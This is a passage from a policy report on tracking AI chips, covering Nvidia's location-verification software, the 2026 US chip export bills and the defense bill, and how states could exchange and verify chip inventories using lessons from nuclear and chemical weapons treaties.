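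That is a good defense of a simple delay check but a weaker defense of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's software also collects data on power use, memory traffic and how heavily each chip is used, and an observer could use this data to work out when a customer is training a large model. A foreign bank or ministry might reasonably refuse to send such data to an American company's cloud service. Nvidia could answer much of this objection by offering a separate program that reports only a chip's identity and location.

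Some people also fear that governments will use tracking to control chips remotely. The fear has some basis, because when Foster first described his plans to Reuters, he wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up as well as to track them. The June text doesn't include that power. It states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area, or anything that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found similar safeguards in an earlier draft. A later Congress, which foreign customers have no vote in, could still remove them.

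Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025. Nvidia responded that its products contain no kill switches or back doors and that both would be bad ideas. Beijing has an obvious interest in discouraging a system for finding chips smuggled into China, but the concern also has some basis, because Chinese customers can't easily inspect Nvidia's firmware. American customers would probably object too if China required location software in equipment they bought from Huawei.

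A programming mistake in new firmware could also let an attacker into thousands of servers. Under the June text, Commerce must prioritize reducing such security risks when it considers stronger mechanisms, and must study whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities. An independent review of the code before its release would reassure customers more than a promise from Nvidia or Commerce.

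In 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, raised a more practical objection. They asked that any mandate wait until a comprehensive review of technical feasibility was done and companies had validated the technology "at a global deployment scale." The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it. Commerce could answer both sides by starting with new Blackwells in the five countries on its stricter license list, publishing the failure rate, and only then including older chips.

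### Spot checks and hardware added to old machines

A physical inspection can show things like the address, the serial number on the hardware and whether the owner has the number of chips it declared, which a delay check can't. Inspections also work on A100s and on clusters with no internet connection. But an inspection only shows where the chips are on one day, while a landmark could repeat its check every hour.

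The Act counts "periodic" audits as a security mechanism, but Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. An owner could borrow chips for the day or, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, fill a warehouse with dummies. Random visits at short notice would make both harder. An inspector could also have each machine sign a random number on the spot, since a dummy can't produce a valid signature.

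The two methods work better together. In the earlier example of a Malaysian data center with 2,000 H100s, inspectors needed to check about 220 at random for a 90 percent chance of discovering that 20 had gone to China. Suppose 1,900 of the chips first responded to a nearby landmark quickly enough to rule out China. Any chips in China would have to be among the other 100, so inspectors could determine for certain whether any were missing by checking only those.

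For chips that can't sign a message, a regulator could add a small security module to the server, with its own key to sign replies to the landmarks. The module would prove only its own location, so it would also need a way to detect when someone opened the server or removed the chips. Tamper-evident seals are cheaper, but an inspector has to return to check them.

Installing such modules would be slow. If all of the roughly 700,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 were still in use, in servers of eight, there would be 87,500 servers to modify. A team that could modify ten a day would need 8,750 working days, so finishing in a year would take 35 teams. Each server would have to be switched off, and its owner would have to let the team in. The Chip Security Act would not compel these installations, since it does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware.

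All that work would cover only about 1 percent of the world's computing power. For export enforcement, random visits to the largest A100 sites would be a better use of the money. Added hardware makes more sense under an agreement between rival states, where neither side would trust software written by the other's companies.

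## Winning political support for monitoring

Nvidia can add a location check to some installed chips, but a reluctant owner will accept it only if someone has the power to require it. In the United States, the House and Senate must pass a law creating that power, and the president must sign it. The Commerce Department then has to write the rules, chip designers have to supply the software, and foreign governments have to let inspectors in.

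By early December 2026, three bills aimed at China's access to AI chips had come close to passing Congress. All three concern exports, so their progress is weak evidence of whether Congress would also make American companies list the chips they keep in the United States.

### The White House and the GAIN AI Act

The White House supported the idea of location checks before Congress voted on any. The Trump administration included it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's architects, said officials were discussing software and physical changes to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. Republican supporters of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks or inventories for exported chips, have since presented it as the president's policy.

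The administration was less willing to restrict sales. In August 2025 it announced a deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China in return for giving the government 15 percent of the sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). It later said it would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. The Treasury earns nothing from smuggled chips, which may be one reason the White House found tracking easier to support than a ban.

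The first big fight was over the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Mondaq explains that chipmakers seeking an export license would have had to certify four things:

- they had offered the chips to American buyers first
- they had no backlog of American orders, and the export would not create one
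- foreign customers were not getting better prices or terms
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their own home market

Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers and companies could not use. Opponents doubted there was a serious shortage at home and warned that the act would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers.

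The Senate included the act in the defense bill it passed on October 9, 2025. A similar House proposal never reached a floor vote, and negotiators left the act out of the final bill that December, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports. According to Eastland, Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with White House backing. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, though this is an opponent's figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in early December. He told reporters that American companies had to be able to compete worldwide, and argued that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI.

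The GAIN AI Act had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate, but it was dropped in the final negotiations. Although the Act would not have tracked chips after their sale, its defeat shows that a tracking bill with similar support could also fail.

### The three bills of 2026

Many of the same lawmakers tried again in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three bills by large majorities.

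| Bill | Main purpose | Committee vote | Effect on existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a say in chip exports to China | 42–2, January 21 | Covers some resales and transfers |
| Chip Security Act | Detect diversion of exported chips | 42–0, March 26 | Mainly covers chips that are exported again or transferred |
| MATCH Act | Restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment | 36–8, April 22 | None |

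The AI Overwatch Act would require licenses for certain chips and temporarily ban sales of the most powerful ones to countries such as China. Congress could block a license by joint resolution. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared this to the review of foreign arms sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming that the bill would weaken Trump's position against China. Republican Darrell Issa, who voted present, objected that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review to come at the start of the process so that it would not delay production.

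Congress would probably block few sales, because a president can veto a joint resolution, but it would still learn about them. The bill as introduced required Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, as Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

Reports of the vote on the Chip Security Act differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives no count. Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026), a third-party copy of congressional records, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* gives the same result. The recorded count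 is probably right. Members can ask for a recorded vote after a voice vote, which may explain the discrepancy.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast argues that China cannot make its own advanced chips without these tools. If he is right, the act would slow the growth of the stock of chips that Western governments find hardest to trace, but it would not help them find the chips Huawei has already installed.

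On the day it approved the MATCH Act, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also passed several smaller bills that might do more to locate existing chips. Its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists bills to post more export control officers abroad (41–3), to reward and protect whistleblowers (43–1) and to allow ten years for bringing export control cases (44–0). An officer in Southeast Asia or an informant inside a data center could expose the diversion of an H100 sold in 2023. The ten-year limit would help less if BIS kept its five-year record-keeping rule. Eastland names only the three larger bills as part of the defense package.

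### The route through the defense bill

Supporters attached the three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for the last half century. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to put all three in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the main bill, according to a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*Tech*, 2026). The amendment shortened the AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells to China from two years to 18 months. The tech industry opposed all three bills, and the administration had not taken a public position.

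The defense bill then stalled in the Senate, where a motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14 because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. The House passed its own version eight days later by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version had no comparable chip provisions. Some news reports in November described the three bills as already part of the Senate's version, but Kasanmascheff notes that a ban on exporting the most powerful chips was still only in a proposed amendment on November 23.

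The November elections gave the bills more powerful supporters. Democrats won control of Congress starting in January, and Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final text. The White House also added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act that address Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers, and administration officials gave technical comments on the MATCH Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

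Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose approval the bills needed. He gave it on December 3, Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the talks. Equipment makers won one concession in those talks. They could continue to service restricted machines in China with US permission. The Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

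Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill. Members will be voting on the whole package, so even a large majority would not show how many of them want chip tracking. The committee's 42–0 vote is better evidence of support for tracking, although less than a tenth of the House took part.

Commerce would also have to use its new powers, and a department that did not want to offend chipmakers could choose the weakest checks the law allows. Warren accuses the department of clearing Nvidia's exports and cites reports that it silenced investigators looking into possible smuggling by the Singapore company Megaspeed. Nobody has proved this, but senators have called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

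### Nvidia's changed account

Two smuggling cases gave the bills' supporters strong arguments. The committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, and in November attention turned to Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. The cases probably made the bills seem more urgent, but they did not create the coalition. The AI Overwatch Act had cleared the committee before the indictment, and all three bills were in the Senate amendment months before November.

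Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. In November 2026, CEO Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On December 3, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia's chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgment of the problem. Huang also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centers, which is hard to reconcile with a complete count.

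Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said the problem arose "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". That fits what investigators have found about resale. Nvidia can use it to argue that it should not be punished for sales it never saw, while supporters of tracking can argue that only a legal duty on every seller would cover those sales.

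Three days before the hearing, Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, promised physical inspections after delivery, and said it would support legislation to authorize the new US restrictions on remote access, according to TechRadar. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the company is also creating the post of chief compliance officer. Nvidia will find it hard to argue that Congress is asking for the impossible while it is making thousands of servers report their location. But it could relax its own program once attention fades, without needing Congress or Commerce to act as it would with a law.

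### Who gains and who pays

Lawmakers worried about China argue that a promise not to divert a chip means little if nobody checks. Monitoring also appeals to people who want more exports, since the government can approve a sale more confidently if it can find the chips afterwards. In April, Mast's committee voted 37 to 7 for a bill to promote exports of American AI hardware and software. Before the March vote, *Action Alert* (2026) from the advocacy group FDD Action urged committee members to support the Chip Security Act.

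The chipmakers' best argument is about competition. Huang has called US chip restrictions a "failure" and warned that they speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Tracking could also raise costs and provoke retaliation. In April, China's commerce ministry promised to take necessary steps to protect Chinese companies if the export bills became law, according to The Straits Times' *China says US export bills risk disrupting chip supply chains*.

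This argument works better against a sales ban than against tracking. A ban forces a Chinese customer to buy elsewhere, while a location check is little burden to an honest Malaysian customer. Nvidia also has much more to lose from a ban. Some analysts thought licensed sales to China could bring it as much as $30 billion in a year, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. But by late 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

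Firms that sell location technology would gain customers from a mandate. They can reasonably argue that outside measurement is more credible than a chip seller's audit of its own customers. But they have an interest in making the system sound ready, so Commerce should test their products before requiring anyone to buy them.

The exemptions matter a great deal to American cloud companies. The AI Overwatch Act would exempt trusted US companies that send chips abroad under their own control and meet security standards. Microsoft or Amazon could then face less paperwork than a foreign neocloud with identical servers. The neocloud could fairly call this protectionism, although a large American company with assets in the US is easier to punish if it breaks the rules.

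Host countries can complain that they bear the cost of a policy made in Washington. Malaysia, for example, loses business if a data center near Kuala Lumpur loses a Chinese tenant.

### Listing chips at home

At the December hearing, Scott said of the two parties, "We are of one mind when it comes to US national security." Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but she treated that as a separate and more disputed question (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whatever people thought of AI regulation, she said, she had not met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. She had summarized the tracking proposal as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

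A chip that stays in the United States would not be tagged, and none of the three bills would require its owner to declare it. The votes for them are therefore weak evidence of support for a register of American owners, which might well split the coalition. Scott described AI as a race the country must win, and a senator who agrees with him can support export checks while opposing new duties for the American companies in that race, which would have to provide most of the register's entries.

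Some members of both parties are interested in overseeing domestic AI. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. A November 2026 draft of the bill would set federal minimum safeguards for powerful AI models. But a developer can meet a safety standard for a model without telling the government where its chips are.

The same caution applies to "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter by AI company employees, and to the companies' endorsements of it. Verifying a slower pace of development requires knowing how much computing power each developer has, including from chips it bought years ago. But a company can favor a slower pace and still refuse to list its chips, so only an explicit commitment to declare them should count as support for a register.

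Supporters of a domestic register might win more support by focusing on smuggling. The Chip Security Act's main duty begins when somebody exports a chip. If a front company buys servers in California and ships them out labeled as something else, the seller may believe no export has taken place. A register of American owners would at least show that the servers were missing. It could also help BIS see where Chinese companies rent computing power inside the United States, if data centers had to name their large tenants.

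These arguments could persuade lawmakers who care mainly about China to support monitoring resellers, small cloud companies and certain tenants. They are a much weaker case for a full inventory of Microsoft's data centers, where diversion is unlikely. Congress might therefore approve a domestic register that omits most American computing power.

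## Agreeing an inventory between states

Even if Congress ordered a complete American register, which seems unlikely, China would have no right to see it and little reason to believe it. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese register. An agreement could give each side the right to see the other's register and check its accuracy. States have never negotiated such an agreement for AI chips, so the most useful experience comes from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, where inspectors also had to deal with stocks that existed before the treaty.

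### No treaty requires a declaration

A state has to reveal its military or industrial assets only if it has agreed to. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. No treaty in force requires an inventory of AI chips. World trade law also lets governments withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

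The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, comes closest in subject matter. Its 42 members maintain common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including some computers and electronics, and promise to control exports of them. Twice a year they exchange totals of the licenses they have granted to sell the more sensitive civilian goods to non-members. These promises have no legal force. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members. The United States adopted its AI chip controls on its own, and adding them to the common lists would require the consent of every member, including Russia. Even then, members would have to report only sales, not how many chips they already had.

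The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a better model for an inventory. Since the early 1990s, governments have used it to report their yearly imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons, and the UN also invites them to report what they hold. But reporting is voluntary, and the register doesn't cover chips. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding on states that join it, but their duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't require states to report hardware, and it leaves out national security.

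### What Article V would require

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for an exchange of inventories. Article V of their draft agreement of November 2025 would require each state to find the clusters within its jurisdiction, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them to a new organization, the Coalition Technical Body. This body would answer to an Executive Council that would initially include only the United States and China.

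| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Locate all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into declared facilities | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Submit the first register | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice of any planned transfer of chips | 14 days before the transfer |
| Open a suspected site to a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the council calls for one |

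For each cluster, the register must give the location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". A state could abuse that exception to withhold identifiers. But states would have to list even a warehouse of unused H100s, because the draft treats chips at the same location as a cluster.

Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. But a state may not spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, and the drafters suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Other states could monitor the consolidation as it happened by sending inspectors to visit sites, compare documents with hardware and join the local authorities' inspections.

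The main nuclear and chemical weapons treaties allow about 30 days for a first declaration. Governments may need the longer period of 120 days for AI chips because most of the chips belong to companies, whereas a government usually knows where its own chemical weapons are. Scher and colleagues expect that states could locate large data centers within weeks, but that bringing the chips together could take longer because some countries would have to build space for them.

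If the world's computing power continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, it would increase by about 27 percent in the ninety days between updates. The transfer notices should cover much of what changes in that time. They apply to moves within a country as well as exports, the technical body must approve each move, and inspectors may watch it.

The rule that broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction would create a lot of work. At the failure rates discussed earlier, 0.92 and 5 percent a year, a site with 100,000 chips would have between 18 and 96 failures a week. The owner also could not sell parts from broken chips without permission, so the chips would pile up between official visits. Monthly visits to the largest sites would probably be enough, but thousands of small owners would also need visits.

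### Who may inspect a suspected site

A state that suspects another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the council calls for the inspection, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it while they waited to get in. The searches matter because a hundred H100 servers with eight chips each weigh about 13 tonnes, so a single truck could empty a small site. Both states must approve the inspectors. No state would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

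The weak point is that the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Governments have been reluctant to use even that stronger right, and none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

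A veto would at least look suspicious, and both countries could continue to use satellites and other intelligence. The draft forbids them from obstructing each other's satellites or deliberately concealing things. It also gives both countries everything the technical body learns, including every other member's register. France or India might well object to giving Washington and Beijing a list of its data centers while receiving less in return.

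### Baker's scheme and the Oxford report

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, has the narrower aim of enforcing rules on training large models with the newest specialized chips. His system of chip accounts is designed to detect three kinds of cheating: getting such chips to undeclared locations, running them there, and tampering with chips at known locations. Inspectors would check that each chip had its built-in verification mechanism and that nobody had altered it. He estimates that inspections would cost about the same as those states already accept for nuclear energy, or less.

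*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is more about what declared hardware is doing. It covers how one state could test another's claims about its AI development and use without learning the secrets of its models and data.

The proposals would therefore require different declarations. Scher and colleagues want states to declare every cluster above a low limit, including old chips and hardware not intended for AI. Baker's accounts work best for new chips, because an A100 sold in 2021 has no treaty mechanism for an inspector to examine. The Oxford group needs to know about the data centers whose work it wants to check, but a list of chips is only the starting point for those checks.

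The proposals also differ on access. Baker takes his model from nuclear inspections, in which an international agency checks declared sites and national intelligence services alert it to undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a much larger role by requiring inspectors from both countries to approve each medium-sized training run in person. The Oxford approach would reveal the least to outsiders. For chips already in circulation, the broad declaration in Article V seems necessary, because any exempt category would be an obvious place to hide computing power. States would be more likely to sign it if the checks revealed as little as the Oxford group intends.

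### South Africa's nuclear inventory

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its first inventory of nuclear material on October 30. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, then had to judge whether the inventory was complete. The main difficulty was a pilot enrichment plant that had produced weapons-grade uranium for years without international supervision. Inspectors studied the plant's old operating and accounting records, estimated how much uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declared amount.

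When South Africa declared its inventory of nuclear material in 1991, it did not mention that it used to have nuclear weapons. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs, started a seventh and dismantled them all. Each bomb is thought to have contained about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or roughly 330 kilograms for the six. The 1991 inventory already included that uranium. The IAEA eventually concluded that the declared total was consistent with the enrichment plant's production, given the uncertainties in the old data.

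The inspectors could reach that conclusion because the plant had kept its records and a cooperative government let them read everything. Even so, checking that one plant's output took them about two years. A country's AI chips come from many suppliers, and some of the companies that bought them no longer exist.

### Chemical weapons in Libya and Syria

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. In March it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, some 1,390 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors visited the declared stock over the following years without learning that the list was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported a further stock that included just over 500 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. The added agent weighed between one and two tonnes, or around 5 percent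 of the total. Inspectors examined the shells in January 2012 at the same desert depot that held the declared mustard agent.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international mission had removed them by June 2014. By then the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, had sent a team to examine gaps in the declaration. The team found traces of nerve agents in samples from places where Syria had not declared any. In 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and an international inquiry held the government responsible. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but 19 of the 26 issues that the team had raised were still open when Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In 2025 the organization said that more than 100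 sites might need investigation, compared with the fewer than 30 that Assad's government had declared.

Routine visits to declared sites did not expose the omissions in either country. In Libya, a new government volunteered the information. In Syria, the evidence came from laboratory samples and attacks with weapons it was supposed to have given up.

Baker finds the same pattern in nuclear inspections, where an earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems since then. That is encouraging, although there may be failures that nobody has discovered.

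Chips would be harder to verify than chemical weapons in one respect: sarin leaves residues that a laboratory can identify years later, but a data center whose servers have been removed may leave inspectors only power and cooling equipment to test. They would depend more on purchase records, electricity bills and people who worked there. Article V lets the technical body demand custody records for transfers but doesn't require states to submit a history of their stock with the first register. It would be stronger if each state also had to report how many chips it had made, imported, exported and scrapped in every year since about 2020. Inspectors could then check the declared stock against past records, as they did for South African uranium. To hide a cluster, a state would have to falsify several years of accounts, which other countries' export records could contradict.

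### Military computing and unequal holdings

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to let foreigners into their data centers. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but they concede that other members might consider separate rules unfair. Baker is more optimistic about declarations. He points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

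Cryptography could make a first declaration less risky. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that a state commit to a complete list at the start while keeping its entries secret. The state would reveal them in stages, and the other side could check each time that the original list was unchanged. The researchers had North Korea's nuclear program in mind, but the method would suit military chips too. A state could disclose its commercial data centers first and its military ones after some years of successful inspections. The method prevents later editing, but it can't correct for a cluster that the state left out at the start.

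The same percentage error also leaves out more computing power in the state with larger holdings. The five large American technology companies held about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the American register omitted 5 percent of that, about the share missing from Libya's first declaration, the gap would be 710,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. China had about 1.7 million H100e, including smuggled chips, so a 5 percent gap there would be 85,000. China could reasonably ask for tighter limits on American errors. But the smaller gap matters too, because 85,000 H100e could in theory repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about 13 hours, at the speeds the draft assumes.

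China may also fear that an inventory would preserve the American lead. A count alone wouldn't do that, but Article V is part of an agreement that stops large training runs and lets the council limit chip production. A state with a twelfth of the world's computing power has less reason to accept a freeze than the leading state, unless it is equally worried about what AI could do.

Smuggled chips make up perhaps a third of China's computing power, and a register with their serial numbers would help American prosecutors find out who sold them. Beijing would therefore be tempted to leave these chips out or to claim that the numbers were not available. The two governments could agree not to use the register to enforce export controls, much as a domestic amnesty protects owners who come forward. Many members of Congress would find that hard to accept after spending two years on bills against smuggling.

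### Distrust of inspectors and chips

Chinese officials have reacted badly to American proposals of this kind. The two countries held their first official AI talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

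Governments have some reason to be suspicious of inspections. In 1999, US officials admitted that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections as cover to spy on Iraq. An inspector who enters a Chinese data center to read serial numbers could also learn how its operators build large clusters from weaker chips, and that knowledge has commercial and military value.

Remote checks would have the same problem. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors would have similar doubts about a message from a Huawei chip. The two sides could choose inspection equipment together and examine it before use. The IAEA already depends on equipment left in other countries' facilities, including more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, as Scher and colleagues note. A seal on a server rack would at least show whether someone had opened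 the rack since the last visit, without relying on the chips' own software.

### States outside the agreement

Article V would bind only the states that join, and each would report the clusters within its jurisdiction. It is unclear from the draft whether that includes foreign subsidiaries, so an American company's chips in a country outside the agreement might go unreported. The United States could close this gap by requiring its companies to declare their chips wherever they are.

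The draft tries to discourage countries from staying out. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would normally allow sales to each other. That threat should work on a country that wants new Nvidia chips every year, but it doesn't affect the chips an outsider already has. A country that planned to stay out would have a reason to stock up before the agreement took effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

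Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles and lets IAEA inspectors in under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing has tolerated this for decades, but it might be less willing to accept an arrangement that covered the island's most important industry.

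### Where US-China talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to begin what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but no discussion of comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

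On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda with three main items: testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). None of these involves counting chips. He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced a separate formal session since September.

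The leaders met on November 19, the day the new US rule on overseas data centers took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI. In the same week, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

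The United States and China currently treat chips as a trade dispute. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China may buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the big disagreements that remained after the meeting. A Chinese negotiator would probably want some relief from those controls in exchange for an inventory. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would seem to rule out anything like the draft's technical body.

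Some of this work may be easier in unofficial talks. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a busy round of private meetings between American and Chinese experts, which diplomats call Track Two. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part, says that years of such meetings made possible the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in these talks could work out a common unit for computing power, or test an inspection at a commercial data center that both governments already know about.

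Baker's history supports starting small. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For chips, each government could begin by giving the other a list of its largest commercial data centers and their total capacity in H100e. Satellite images and press reports have already revealed most of those sites, so each side would reveal little new information and could check the other's list against what it already knows. Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report the figures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

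## Finding undeclared clusters and judging what is missing

After its reporting deadline, a national registrar has to look for clusters that nobody declared, as would two governments that had exchanged lists of their data centers. Some owners will have failed to report through carelessness and others on purpose, but in both cases the difficulty of finding a cluster depends mainly on its size. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is easier to find than one of 16 because it uses as much electricity as a small city, whereas 16 H100s fit into two servers.

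### What works at each size

In an appendix to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of locating clusters that range in size from 1 to 100,000 H100e. They rate each method twice, once for a government searching its own territory and once for states checking on each other. The table combines eight of these ratings. "Strong" means they call the method very useful, and "weak" means they say it helps but nobody should rely on it.

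| Method | Searching at home | Checking another state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong from 10,000 H100e up, weak at 1,000 | The same |
| Electricity use | Weak from 10,000 up | Strong from 10,000 up |
| Inspections | Strong from 100 up, weak at 16 | The same |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Strong from 100 up, weak at 16 | Weak from 16 up |
| Informants | Weak from 16 up | Strong from 16 up |
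| Sales records | Strong from 1,000 up, weak at 100 and 16 | Strong from 16 up |
| Black market monitoring | Weak at 1,000, strong at 100 and 16 | Strong from 16 to 10,000 |
| Sting operations | Strong at 100 and 16 | Not useful |

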